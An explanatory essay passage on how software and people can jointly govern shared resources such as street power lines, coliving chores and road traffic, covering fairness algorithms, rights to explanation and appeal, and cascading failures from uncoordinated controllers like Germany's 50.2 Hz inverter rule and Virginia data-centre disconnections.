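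In the extended game, the agents also state a demand, receive an allocation and then take some amount, which may be more than they were due. There is never enough for everyone in a single round, though there is enough over many rounds to keep everyone satisfied. Six of Rescher's claims each put the agents in order:

| Claim | Who comes first |
| --- | --- |
| Equality | Whoever has received least so far |
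| Need | Whoever has asked for least on average |
| Contribution | Whoever has put in most on average |
| Effort | Whoever has been a member longest |
| Social usefulness | Whoever has spent most time as head |
| Supply and demand | Whoever has most often taken exactly what they were allocated |

These definitions involve political choices. Putting modest demands first discourages exaggeration, but it would put household 1, which has the greatest need, at the back of the queue. Rewarding time served as head recognizes unpaid work, but it also gives office-holders a reason to stay in office, which is what Michels feared.

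The software combines the claims using Borda scoring. With three households, each claim gives 3 points to the household it ranks first, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. The example below applies this method with two changes. The claim based on need now ranks households from largest need to smallest, and the order for past allocations is invented.

| Points from each claim | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 |
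| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Least received so far | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total, with equal weights | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The software ranks the households by their totals and meets each request in full until the supply runs out. Household 2 gets its 6 kWh and household 3 gets its 4. That leaves 2 kWh, which is too little to meet household 1's request for 8.

Then the households vote on the weights. Each household ranks the claims by how many points it received under each, and gives 3 points to the first, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. Tied claims split their points equally. Household 1 gives 3 points to need and 1.5 to each of the others. Household 2 gives 3 to contribution and 1.5 to each of the others. Household 3 gives 3 to past allocations, 2 to contribution and 1 to need. Contribution ends up with 6.5 points, past allocations with 6 and need with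 5.5. The average is 6, so contribution gains weight and need loses some.

Household 1 has now lost out on both the power and the rule. But if it has become the least served of the three, the claim based on past allocations gives it 3 points the next evening, raising its total to 7, against 6 for household 2 and 5 for household 3. Household 1 then moves to the front, as long as the weights have changed only slightly.

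This is how the simulation produced fair totals from unfair rounds. The researchers measured fairness with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and close to 1 when one member of a large group receives everything. If three households took turns using the whole supply, the index would be 0.67 each evening but 0 for the three evenings combined.

Pitt and Mertzani compare the self-adjusting weights with fixed weights, random allocation and a ration. Self-adjusting weights were the only method under which the system lasted and agents who kept the rules also came out ahead, and those agents preferred it. It was also fairer over time than fixed weights or a ration. Pitt and Diaconescu add that it could be made fairer than random allocation and a strict queue.

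These are encouraging results for a shared car charger, where a driver who waits today can go first tomorrow. They are less so for heating, because extra warmth on Thursday doesn't make up for a freezing Wednesday. Pitt and Diaconescu accept that some people may prefer a slightly unfair arrangement they can rely on to a fairer one that keeps changing. The agents also voted by formula for whatever had served them best. They couldn't argue, form alliances or take pity on household 1, so the simulation says little about how neighbours would vote. (Nor does Borda scoring escape the difficulty that Arrow's theorem describes, since the order of two households can depend on a third.)

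### Who may change the constitution

So far the software has only applied rules and counted votes. In the later paper *Self-governing systems* (2025), Jeremy Pitt, Asimina Mertzani and the political scientist Josiah Ober consider what should happen when it also gives advice, supervises people and proposes new rules. They define a self-governing system as a group of independent members, human or artificial, who pursue shared and private interests under rules that they have agreed on and can change. A system isn't self-governing if an outside authority makes all the decisions.

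Pitt, Mertzani and Ober give the example of a shared office. A program meant to save energy turns off the lights and heating, and the workers turn them back on so they can see and stay warm. In a self-governing office, the program would propose settings and the workers would accept, change or reject them. The danger is that the program gradually starts to decide which options people see. They compare this to early text editors, whose users complained that the editor's current mode determined what they could do.

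The paper argues that software should not have an equal say in constitutional choices, meaning agreement on a framework for compromise between people with conflicting aims. Such agreement depends on the parties seeing each other as equal partners in a common enterprise. A rule that shuts down anyone who breaks it would also be a very different matter for a person than for a program. The paper concludes that human values take priority as long as AI systems are not persons, and leaves open what would follow if they became persons.

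Giving human values priority is a sensible default, but software usually has its developer's or owner's values rather than its own. The three researchers also raise the harder question of whether the program works for the people inside the system or for somebody outside it. A battery controller that votes on a household's behalf might favour whichever rule sells more batteries, and giving human values priority would not reveal that.

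They also set three conditions for legitimate consent. People must understand what they are agreeing to, take an active part and get something back, and be free to leave. The last condition is hard to meet with a power line, because a household can leave it only by moving or by living without a grid connection. Letting the household leave the street's scheme but keep a minimum supply, like the 4.2 kW guaranteed in Germany, would partly solve this. The street's residents could then make any rule they liked for the capacity above that minimum.

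### When rules change themselves

A system that can change every rule can also destroy its ability to change rules. *Self-governing systems* draws on the philosopher Peter Suber's work on the paradoxes of self-amendment to warn that unrestricted changes tend to make rules paradoxical, inconsistent or incomplete.

All three problems could occur on one street. Suppose the charter allows a two-thirds majority to change any rule.

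- The households use that majority to pass a rule that nobody may ever change the charter. It is unclear whether a later two-thirds majority can repeal it, since the old rule permits the repeal and the new one forbids it.
- One vote bans car charging before midnight, and another guarantees that every car will be full by 11 p.m.
- The households abolish the role of head. Only the head can declare the result of a vote, so they can't vote the role back into existence.

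People usually get out of such a situation by ignoring the written rules. The neighbours would meet, agree that abolishing the head was a mistake, and carry on as if they had never done it. Software would stay stuck because it applies the rules literally.

Keeping some rules fixed while others change helps. Ostrom's levels do this, and so does the software of Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, which fixes the role of head and some of the voting methods. Scott, Mertzani and colleagues (2024), in *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations*, suggest letting a group decide which rules can be changed, with one procedure for locking a rule and another for unlocking it. Members then have to unlock a locked rule before they can change it, and the delay gives them time to notice what they are about to do. No arrangement of levels solves the problem completely, because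 somebody has to choose the top level before there is an agreed rule for choosing it.

### The burden of taking part

Self-government also takes time. *Self-governing systems* cites a study of participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. A privileged minority with the education, time and contacts to follow the complicated procedures came to dominate the process. Michels's prediction may come true most often in this way, when other people stop coming to meetings and a minority gains control without seizing it.

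Scott and colleagues propose that members agree on rules in advance, so that they don't have to discuss every decision. In their simulation, agents share a bicycle with many seats and pedal in search of boxes of energy. They have to decide where to go, who leads and how to divide what they find. Discussing each of these in every round would mean at least 10,000 discussions over 100 games of 100 rounds. Agreeing on the rules once at the start of each game cuts this to 100.

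The agreed rules must still be able to change. In one experiment, the agents could consider only boxes within a set distance. In some runs, they could extend that distance by 5% per turn when their energy fell below half, and reduce it again when they recovered. With 2.5 boxes per agent, they survived for about 80 rounds if they could change the distance and about 40 if they couldn't. Changing the distance helped because the agents emptied the nearby boxes and needed to look further away.

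The experiment doesn't show that advance agreement is as good as discussion, because Scott and colleagues left that comparison for later work. All the agents also proposed the same change for the same reason, so they had no disagreement to resolve. Still, advance agreement would suit machines that act every few seconds. The residents of a street could spend an evening in January agreeing on a charging order and on the conditions for changing it, and the software could apply both until the next meeting.

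### A house that runs on points

Pitt and Diaconescu propose that neighbouring homes with solar panels or small wind turbines form an energy community, pooling their energy and sharing it under rules like these. This is a design, without measurements from a community in operation. People have tried a similar approach to housework.

*Cybernetic Governance in a Coliving House* (Kronovet, Frey and DeSimone, 2025) describes Sage House, a nine-bedroom house in Los Angeles that has had no manager since it opened in September 2022. Sixteen people have lived there, for 11 months on average, and they have filled 98% of the available room time. The residents coordinate through an app that runs inside their messaging service and was designed with Ostrom's principles in mind.

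Each resident owes 100 points a month and earns them by doing chores. A chore gains points until somebody decides it is worth doing. With nine residents, the house has 900 points a month to distribute, or about 30 a day. If washing the dishes receives a tenth of them, it gains 3 points a day and is worth 15 after five days. A resident who thinks the kitchen is always dirty and the yard always clean can ask the app to shift priority from one to the other. Since the total is fixed, making one chore more valuable makes others less so. Residents live close enough to know whether someone has done a chore, and they can vote down a false claim.

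A second part of the app deals with behaviour. Everyone starts with five "hearts" and loses some for missing chores or losing a challenge from a housemate. A resident whose own challenge fails also loses hearts, which discourages frivolous complaints. Lost hearts grow back over time, and some residents told the researchers that this helped them let go of old grievances. Serious or repeated offences lead to financial penalties, which the lease makes enforceable in court.

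The burden on residents is modest, at two to four hours of chores and one 90-minute meeting a month. Participation was uneven but not extremely uneven, with 42% of the residents making 80% of the shared purchases. Residents who lost hearts for shirking rarely seemed to do it again.

All this is promising, but it comes from one house with no comparison. Kronovet co-owns the house, lived there for the first year and owns the company that mainly develops the app. He and his colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the software from that of the house's capable residents. Below-market rents would also help fill rooms in Los Angeles under almost any chore system.

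Residents said they wanted to save for large purchases, yet they emptied the shared account every month, and nobody made even a spreadsheet to plan ahead. In spring 2024 the app gained separate named accounts, and savings began to build up in the one for major purchases. The residents had always been free to vote on every purchase, but they couldn't save until the software changed.

Whoever writes the code therefore has a power that votes inside the app can't limit. Frey had made the general argument earlier, with Keegan and Krafft, in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019). They criticize influential advice on building online communities for assuming a single designer who can impose changes, and for treating members' participation mainly as a way to get them to comply. They want every digital institution to have a "constitutional layer" of amendment rules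 that let many kinds of people take part. Sage House has some of this, since residents can propose changes to the lists of chores and purchases. For a street of batteries, the equivalent would be a right to alter the charging software, or at least to replace it with a competitor's.

### A cabin that collects its own rent

Sage House has active rule-makers but little automation, and people still wash the dishes. The meditation cabin no1s1 (pronounced "no one's one") is highly automated, but nobody has yet been chosen to govern it. A researcher at ETH Zurich designed the prototype, and Nabben, Wang and Zargham (2024) use it in *Decentralised Governance for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* to ask who should govern it.

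The cabin has solar panels, a battery and its own cryptocurrency wallet. Software sets the maximum stay based on the battery's charge. At 80%, for instance, a visitor may book more than two hours. The visitor pays a deposit and receives a code to show to a camera. The door unlocks if the deposit is confirmed by the payment record on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. A distance sensor detects whether somebody is inside, and the system won't admit anyone else until they leave.

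The team tried the cabin at several live events, which shows that the equipment can work. But its designers made the rules without input from test visitors. Nabben and colleagues consider giving a say to the people who paid for the cabin, those who use it and those who maintain it. They think a mixture would probably work best, perhaps with different rights for each group, such as a vote for one and a veto for another.

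The choice would affect what the cabin does. If investors had all the votes, they might tell it to maximise revenue, and it would rent out every hour it could and spend as little as possible on cleaning. Users would presumably want lower prices, and maintainers more time for repairs. A building can also outlast the people who first made its rules, so Nabben and colleagues want the division of rights to change as it moves from construction to use to demolition. Owning a wallet lets the cabin collect rent, but it doesn't settle who should hold these rights or what the rent is for.

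### How large a group can govern itself

Nine people who share a house can meet to agree on rules, but most drivers on I-24 will never meet. *Technology for Collective Action*, a 2017 editorial in Technology and Society by Pitt, Diaconescu and the activist David Bollier, accepts that Ostrom's principles probably work best for small, local groups that share something physical. It cites the Kyoto Protocol's failure to reduce the world's carbon dioxide emissions as evidence that the principles don't scale up well.

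Ostrom's own answer was her eighth principle, which places small communities inside larger ones. A street would divide the capacity of its line, a district would divide the capacity of its substation among streets, and each level would deal only with problems that the level below couldn't solve. Pitt and Diaconescu find this promising but see an unsolved problem, since a person may belong to several communities with incompatible ideas of fairness. A street that shares by need could belong to a district that shares by contribution. If the street had few solar panels, the district would give it less power in a cold week, and the street would have to pass the shortage on to its members, including those with the greatest need.

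Deciding who belongs to the community is difficult at every level. Ostrom's first principle requires a community to know who its members are, but *Self-governing systems* points out that the founding members have to decide this before anyone else has a vote. Fifty households might agree unanimously to charge their cars at midnight and still lower the voltage for people in the next street, who were not consulted.

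## The case for limits on joint machine decisions

Supporters of limits think that some matters should stay outside joint machine control, and that elsewhere people must be able to refuse, contest the result or leave. The people in the next street, whose voltage drops because of a charging order they never voted on, may want a way to refuse it rather than a better order. Bhorat (2023), who argues for a general right to be free from automated systems, traces anxiety about automation back to antiquity.

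### Wiener and the governing machine

In December 1948, the Dominican friar Père Dubarle reviewed the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in Le Monde. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that collects data on markets and opinion, predicts how people will react and makes the state the best-informed player in every game. Such a state could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned cooperation, without violence. Dubarle doubted that the predictions would stay accurate, because people change how they play when they see the results. The only ways he could think of to keep the game stable were for most players to stay ignorant or to hand their decisions to a few people with arbitrary privileges.

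Wiener argues in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the machine itself is too crude to be frightening. He worries instead that a group of people will use it to control everyone else. Machines have become far more capable since then, but his argument never depended on their being weak. A company that can update all fifty home batteries on a street overnight has some power over the people who live there, even though the batteries have no ambitions.

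Wiener also warns against handing decisions to two kinds of machine. A machine that can't learn takes its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money as compensation for his son's death. A machine that learns may make decisions its owners would never have made or accepted. In both cases, the people who delegated the decision are still responsible for it, so Wiener wants them to examine the principles a machine acts on before they let it decide anything about their conduct.

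He uses a chess machine to distinguish constraints from preferences. If the rules of chess are built in as constraints, the machine can learn new tactics and will still be playing chess, but if they are only preferences, it may learn to do something else. People who want limits on joint decisions are asking for constraints, which must hold even when breaking them would bring gains elsewhere.

### People as parts of a network

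Wiener thought an organisation could turn people into machine parts by using them as "cogs and levers and rods". Germany's ethics commission on automated and connected driving had a similar concern about cars. In the 20 rules it published in June 2017, the commission called central control of all connected vehicles ethically questionable to the extent that it can't safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of the vehicles. It also questioned any legal duty to use fully automated transport, or any arrangement that makes such transport practically inescapable, if people would become mere elements of a network.

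Neither rule is a ban. The commission also accepted that society might be morally required to introduce automated driving if it prevents enough harm. In effect, it put the burden of proof on whoever wants to connect and centrally control every car, which seems right. But the standard of proof is very high. Nobody can completely rule out manipulation of a networked system, so a strict reading would forbid central control permanently.

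A third rule shows how a limit differs from a goal. In an unavoidable accident, the software may not distinguish between victims by personal features such as age. The goal function from the Dutch campus counts a child's death as worse than that of someone over 80, so it would break this rule even if every voter in Germany preferred it.

### Why it might matter who decides

Goal functions of that kind reflect what Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, calls an optimising mindset, which treats ethics as fulfilling as many human preferences as possible. Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that there are many values, that procedures matter as well as outcomes, and that taking part in decisions is itself valuable. In criminal sentencing, for example, even if software chose the same sentence as a good judge, the prisoner would lose something, because no person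 would have weighed the case or could answer for the result. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Tasioulas by his funder, gives a "right to a human decision" as an example of the new human rights he is working on.

Justifying the right is harder. A speaker at the University of Oxford considered three grounds for it: human dignity, the wish to be judged by someone who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values. The speaker concluded that a justification is possible but surprisingly complicated, and that broader principles of justice may often serve people better.

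The first two grounds apply much better to a prisoner's sentence, which is a decision about one person, than to a street where fifty batteries overload a line. No machine has judged any of the street's residents, and there may be no single decision for a human to take over. The democratic ground applies more easily to the street, because everyone there has to live with the outcome and so has a claim to argue about the rules that produced it.

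In *Algorithmic regulation*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2018) uses the title term for systems that manage risk or alter behaviour by continually collecting data from whatever they regulate. She sorts these systems into eight forms based on three choices: whether the standard is fixed or adaptive, whether the system reacts to past behaviour or predicts future behaviour, and whether it acts automatically or only makes recommendations.

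A chapter on machine decisions in *Algorithmic Regulation*, edited by Yeung and Lodge, raises concerns that are partly about procedure, including that no human may be able to take responsibility for a decision, that the people affected may have no chance to participate or contest it, and that it may rest on unlawful or unfairly discriminatory inputs. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2021) highlights the chapter's point that a system can injure someone's dignity without causing material damage. This matters because the European liability rules would give that person nothing.

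Yeung (2019), in *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)*, written for the Council of Europe, argues that states must make sure somebody is responsible for preventing harm and for answering for any that occurs. People choose the overall goal of a learning system, but the system can choose its own intermediate goals, so it may come to behave in ways nobody expected. On the overloaded street, nobody will be responsible unless the state assigns responsibility in advance.

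### Sensors in a care home

Support for limits also comes from people who build these systems. Smart Society was an EU-funded project to engineer large groups of people and machines that solve problems together, for example by offering drivers incentives to avoid congestion. Researchers who studied its ethics warned that such designs could naively fix a narrow range of values and leave no way to revise them. In ride sharing, for example, some women they spoke to worried about accepting a lift at night, alone with a man they didn't know. A system that rewards full cars doesn't take that fear into account, and if it steers a passenger into a particular car, some of the responsibility for what happens there shifts to the system.

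Their most detailed example comes from a care home, where staff and residents wore proximity sensors that recorded whenever a carer came within 1.5 metres of a resident. Another sensor measured the time staff spent at the computer. Carers could then see how they had divided their time among the residents and ask why some got less. The sensors couldn't distinguish a conversation from a carer walking past, so the staff had to interpret the data using what they knew, such as who liked company and who preferred to be left alone.

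The developers first designed a dashboard that ran from 0% to 100%, with colours and a level marked "critical". A consultant on the project made them remove all of this, because it wasn't their job to tell carers what was adequate. The colours would have set a standard of good care, which carers could have met by standing near people until the reading turned green.

The next choice was who could see the data. A carer who sees only her own record can use it to reflect. If her manager sees it too, it becomes an assessment, and she has a reason to improve the numbers instead of the care. One reviewer of the project suggested selling the system to care homes as quality assurance for residents' relatives. The same sensors would then have served a purpose the carers hadn't agreed to.

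The consultant remembered that one of the nine carers in the trial was uncomfortable about wearing a sensor. Nobody forced her, but she gave in because the others were all wearing theirs. A formal right to refuse did little to help her, and it would help less in a larger system. If software matched carers to residents across a whole region, as the researchers imagined, a carer without a sensor would look like one who never visited anybody.

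Residents may find it even harder to refuse. *Ethical considerations in design and implementation of home-based smart care for dementia* (Hine, Nilforooshan and Barnaghi) discusses homes in which sensors alert health workers to worrying patterns of behaviour. Someone with advanced dementia may not understand what the sensors are for.

The Smart Society researchers suggested anonymising the data that managers see, letting residents add comments on the quality of a visit, and repeatedly reviewing the effects. They didn't conclude that such systems should be banned, though they expected some conflicts to remain whatever the design. Their position is reasonable, but it assumes that the reluctant carer will be present at the review and will speak up there when she didn't before.

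### Traffic from people who never asked

The carer was at least asked. People who live on a short cut have no such opportunity when navigation services start to recommend their street. Sztipanovits, Koutsoukos and colleagues, in *Science of design for societal-scale cyber-physical systems*, describe traffic-aware routing as a feedback loop:

1. The service measures how fast traffic is moving on each road.
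2. It calculates the quickest route for each driver.
3. The drivers follow the recommendation or ignore it.
4. Their choices change the traffic, which the service measures again.

In Yeung's terms, the service only makes recommendations, which any driver can refuse but residents can't, because they receive none. Sztipanovits and colleagues describe drivers as winners, who save time and fuel, and previously quiet neighbourhoods as losers, with noise, pollution and a higher risk of accidents.

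An invented example shows how the loop settles. A thousand cars an hour are heading for a bridge. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars an hour that use it, so it takes 30 minutes if everyone stays on it. Two towns, Ashby and Birch, each have a residential street that bypasses the queue. Each street takes 18 minutes plus one minute for every 25 cars an hour that use it. Drivers switch routes until no one can save time by switching.

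| Residential streets open | Cars per hour on each | Everyone's journey, in minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 30 |
| One | 200 | 26 |
| Both | 150 | 24 |

With both streets open, every driver saves six minutes, and a car passes each front door every 24 seconds. The routing service is working as designed, but its objective includes only the driver's journey time, not the effect on residents.

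On 22 January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, began closing about 60 residential streets to through traffic during the morning and evening rush hours, every day of the week. Drivers with no destination in the borough risked a $200 fine. In August 2018, a state Superior Court judge ruled the closures invalid because Leonia had not obtained approval from the state's transportation commissioner.

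The ruling therefore concerned who may close a road. It didn't decide whether residents have any right against a navigation service. Leonia hadn't claimed one, because its rules applied to drivers.

### When refusal moves the cost

A good reason to require a state's approval is that a town can quiet its own streets by sending traffic through its neighbours. In the example, if Ashby closes its street, traffic through Birch rises from 150 cars an hour to 200 and every driver's journey takes two minutes longer. If Birch then closes its street too, all the drivers are back in a 30-minute queue. Leonia's council answered to Leonia's voters, who could still use the streets, and not to the commuters or the neighbouring towns.

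The same thing happens on a power line. Suppose the network operator has to shed 48 kW from a street where 24 cars are charging at 7.4 kW each. If every household takes part, each gives up 2 kW. If eight refuse, the other sixteen have to give up 3 kW each. If twelve refuse, the rest would have to give up 4 kW each, leaving them with 3.4 kW, less than the 4.2 kW that German rules guarantee. The operator then cannot lawfully protect the line by reducing car charging alone, and an overload would affect every household on the street equally, including those that refused.

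Supporters of limits can partly answer this by saying that a burden doesn't become legitimate because machines spread it efficiently. Ashby and Birch were not part of the commuters' problem before the routing service arrived. Calling their refusal a burden on drivers assumes that drivers were entitled to the short cut. This answer works for residential streets, where people can argue about who was entitled to what, but not for the power line, because every household that draws power contributes to the load.

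### Slower, and sometimes less fair

Human decisions also have drawbacks, including delay. On I-24, the learned policy typically reacted to sudden congestion several minutes before reports of it reached the traffic centre. A driver approaching the queue at 70 mph during those minutes would not benefit from a right to have a person choose the speed limit.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't reliably correct a machine's errors. According to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, human review of even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, and a carelessly designed right of appeal could make existing unfairness worse. For example, a confident resident with free evenings is more likely to appeal than one who works nights.

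In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) found that no jurisdiction had precisely defined such a right. He proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would let people challenge a system in court over problems such as discrimination. His proposal is better suited to decisions made every few seconds.

Tasioulas could accept that the machine is more accurate and still object, since he holds that procedures matter apart from their outcomes. Wiener's position needs even less change, because he asks people to examine the principles behind a machine's decisions, which they can do once, in advance. Under both answers, people decide on the rule that generates speed limits instead of deciding each limit. This makes the right much more practical but also weaker, since nobody affected by a particular decision gets a person to look at their case.

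### Explanation, appeal and a manual alternative

Three more modest limits survive these objections in some form. Public support for them has grown. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, report that demand for legally enforceable limits on algorithms is rising, although policymakers had recently treated regulation as harmful to innovation.

A right to an explanation is the least burdensome limit. A contributor to *Algorithmic Regulation* (Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) was unsure whether the EU's data protection law gave people a right to have an automated decision explained afterwards. The EU's Court of Justice removed much of the doubt in February 2025, in a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data.

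But nobody living on a short cut in Birch has been assessed in this way, and the service may hold no data about them. The EU's AI Act includes a separate right to an explanation, but the version adopted in 2024 excludes critical infrastructure, the category that covers road traffic and electricity. That exclusion is hard to defend, because the service could give residents a short, useful explanation without revealing trade secrets, namely that it minimises drivers' journey times and gives no weight to the street.

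Appeals work when a system singles somebody out, for example by suspending a household's charging rights. European data protection law already lets people demand that a human re-examine a fully automated decision with serious effects. As the same contributor to Andrews and colleagues' collection pointed out, the right may have little effect if people rarely use it. Joint decisions pose a bigger difficulty because there may be no individual decision to re-examine, so Birch's residents need to be able to challenge the routing rule together.

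Sztipanovits and colleagues suggest that a service could build systems that accommodate policies agreed in local forums. Suppose the routing service in the example treats each residential street as four minutes slower than it is. Traffic on each street falls from 150 cars an hour to 100, and neither town gains at the other's expense. The main road then takes 26 minutes and the short cuts 22, so a driver can save four minutes by switching to a rival service that ignores the policy. The policy therefore works only if it binds every service, which requires the kind of public authority that Leonia lacked.

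The third limit is a manual alternative. A non-binding 2022 White House blueprint for AI rights asked for "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* presents this as going beyond existing human rights. A manual alternative is easiest to grant when one person's refusal puts little burden on others. The reluctant carer could have kept a written diary of her visits, as long as only she saw it.

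A household on a shared power line can refuse the software, but it must still stay within the line's physical limit. The German rules come close to allowing this kind of refusal. Someone who never charges a car at more than 4.2 kW is unaffected by the operator's cap and can use a mechanical timer instead of anyone's algorithms, though the car takes longer to charge.

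## Can the joint behaviour be foreseen from each system's rules?

Fifty home batteries that respond to the same electricity price can overload a street's power line, even though each one is easy to predict. To foresee the overload, someone has to add up the batteries' effects, and the total is less obvious when devices react to each other.

### One controller, two controllers, three

Suppose the voltage on a street is 10 volts too high, and a controller measures the error and removes 80% of it. That leaves 2 volts, and the next correction leaves 0.4. Suppose there is also a second, identical controller that isn't coordinated with the first. Each measures the 10-volt error and removes 8 volts, so the voltage ends up 6 volts too low. The next correction overshoots in the other direction, but by less, and the swings die out. Three controllers remove 24 volts, which leaves the voltage 14 volts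 too low, and every further correction makes the error bigger.

| Controllers | Error at the start, in volts | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | −6 | 3.6 | −2.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 10 | −14 | 19.6 | −27.4 | 38.4 |

Engineers call the share of the error that a controller removes at each step its gain. If *n* controllers each have gain *k*, an error *e* turns into

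new error = *e* − *nke* = (1 − *nk*) × *e*

The error shrinks only if 1 − *nk* is between −1 and 1, so *nk* must lie between 0 and 2. Between 1 and 2, the controllers overshoot but still settle. At exactly 2, the voltage swings back and forth by the same amount for ever, and above 2 the swings grow. With a gain of 0.8, adding a third device to the street raises *nk* to 2.4, which is above the limit.

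One of these controllers would perform excellently if a laboratory tested it alone, and nothing inside it changes when a neighbour buys another. The joint behaviour can be predicted exactly from the devices' rules and the number of devices sharing the line, but not from the rules alone, because they don't include that number.

One remedy is to lower the gain. Fifty devices are stable together if each has a gain below 0.04. At 0.03 their joint gain is 1.5, but a device that is the only one on its street would then need 23 steps to halve an error. Another remedy is to take turns. If three controllers with a gain of 0.8 act one after another, and each measures before it acts, they leave 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the error, or 0.8%. The same controllers made the error grow without this coordination protocol, which is like the rule on I-24 that the signs decide in order.

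The formula assumes that all the controllers measure the same error at the same moment and that their effects add up. Real devices measure at different places and with different delays. Many also do nothing below a threshold and respond fully and immediately above it, and a threshold of this kind caused the trouble in Germany.

### Every inverter at 50.2 hertz

Every device on a power grid can measure the grid's frequency, so frequency works as a shared signal that nobody has to send. In continental Europe it stays close to 50 Hz. It rises when generators supply more power than people use and falls when they supply less.

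From 2005 and 2006, German rules required solar panels and other generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. The rule makes sense for one installation, because a frequency that high means there is too much power. Solar power was negligible at the time, according to Döring of the consultancy Ecofys. But by 2011, about 9 GW of it could have switched off at once on a sunny day, while Europe's reserve could replace only 3 GW, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry. If 9 GW switched off in response to a surplus of 2 GW, the inverters would remove 4.5 times the surplus.

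ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by the association of Europe's grid operators, simulated what would follow. The simulation begins on a sunny day with low demand and a frequency that is already a little high, at 50.1 Hz:

1. A fault cuts off 2 GW of demand, and the frequency rises to 50.2 Hz.
2. About 6.3 GW of small generators switch off together, which turns the surplus into a shortage.
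3. The frequency falls through 49.8, 49.7 and 49.6 Hz. Another 0.7 GW switches off, because these generators also have lower limits.
4. At 49.5 Hz, more than 5 GW follows.
5. The grid's last defence, automatic load shedding, starts to disconnect customers.

This milder version assumed that Germany and Italy had already adjusted most of their old equipment. ENTSO-E expected that, without those adjustments, the first stage of load shedding would not stop the collapse when solar and wind output was high.

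Reconnection could restart the cycle. When the frequency returns to normal, all the inverters detect this at once and feed in their full power. The surplus returns, the frequency passes 50.2 Hz and they all switch off again. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* calls this the "yo-yo effect". Something similar happened with wind farms in November 2006, when the European grid split into three parts. In the part with too much power, wind farms kept disconnecting and reconnecting at around 50.2 Hz. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) says this brought some areas close to collapse, and that with the solar capacity of 2012 the same event would have ended in a total blackout.

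The solution was for inverters to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose, instead of all disconnecting at 50.2 Hz. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inverters producing a total of 9 GW reduce their output by 4% for every tenth of a hertz above 50.2. At 50.3 Hz, they cut 0.36 GW instead of all 9. If the surplus is larger, the frequency rises further and they cut more, until supply and demand balance. As the frequency falls, they restore their output just as gradually, so they don't all return at once. ENTSO-E recommended that equipment that had disconnected completely wait until the frequency had been stable for one to five minutes, and then add no more than 20% of full power per minute.

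*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) found about 315,000 existing solar installations that needed a change. For older inverters that couldn't reduce their power gradually, it also allowed a cruder fix: giving different types different switch-off frequencies. Each inverter would still switch off abruptly, but their combined output would fall in steps as the grid frequency rose. New installations were to reduce their power gradually. The grid researcher Bernd Engel explains in pv Europe that German solar systems have done this since 2012 instead of simply switching off.

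Multiplying the capacity behind a typical inverter by the number of inverters with the same setting was enough to foresee the joint behaviour. In 2005, the result would have been reassuring because there were few such inverters. The rule became dangerous as their number grew, even though nobody changed it.

### Data centres that leave together

The same pattern has since appeared among electricity users. Northern Virginia has a very high concentration of data centres, which protect their computers from disturbances by switching to batteries and then to their own generators. Three times in two years, a fault on a single power line has led many of them to disconnect from the grid simultaneously.

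The first time was on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. Such faults often clear by themselves, so automatic equipment at each end of the line tried three times to switch it back on. This fault was permanent, and every attempt caused another dip in voltage. The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid's protection handled each one correctly.

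A data centre's batteries can easily cover a dip that short and then return the load to the grid. But many of the data centres also had a scheme that moves them to backup power if it detects three disturbances within a minute, and keeps them there until a person switches them back. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW, out of roughly 1,500 MW in total, left the grid and stayed off for hours.

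Counting dips is a sensible precaution for a single data centre against an unreliable supply, and it is also sensible for the grid to try three times to restore a line. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the two. The timings suggest that this might easily have been avoided. If the grid's equipment had waited just over a minute between the second and third dips and kept its other intervals, no minute would have contained three dips. But whoever set the intervals had no reason to consider this without knowing that the data centres were counting.

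About 1,500 MW disconnected in a similar event on 17 February 2025. The third and largest event came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another 230 kV line. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, and the local utility, Dominion, found that data centres disconnected in two waves this time. First, 2,970 MW transferred to backup power, which reduced the flow through the lines and raised the voltage. The high voltage then led another 1,099 MW to disconnect, so the second group was reacting largely to the first group's protective switch to backup power.

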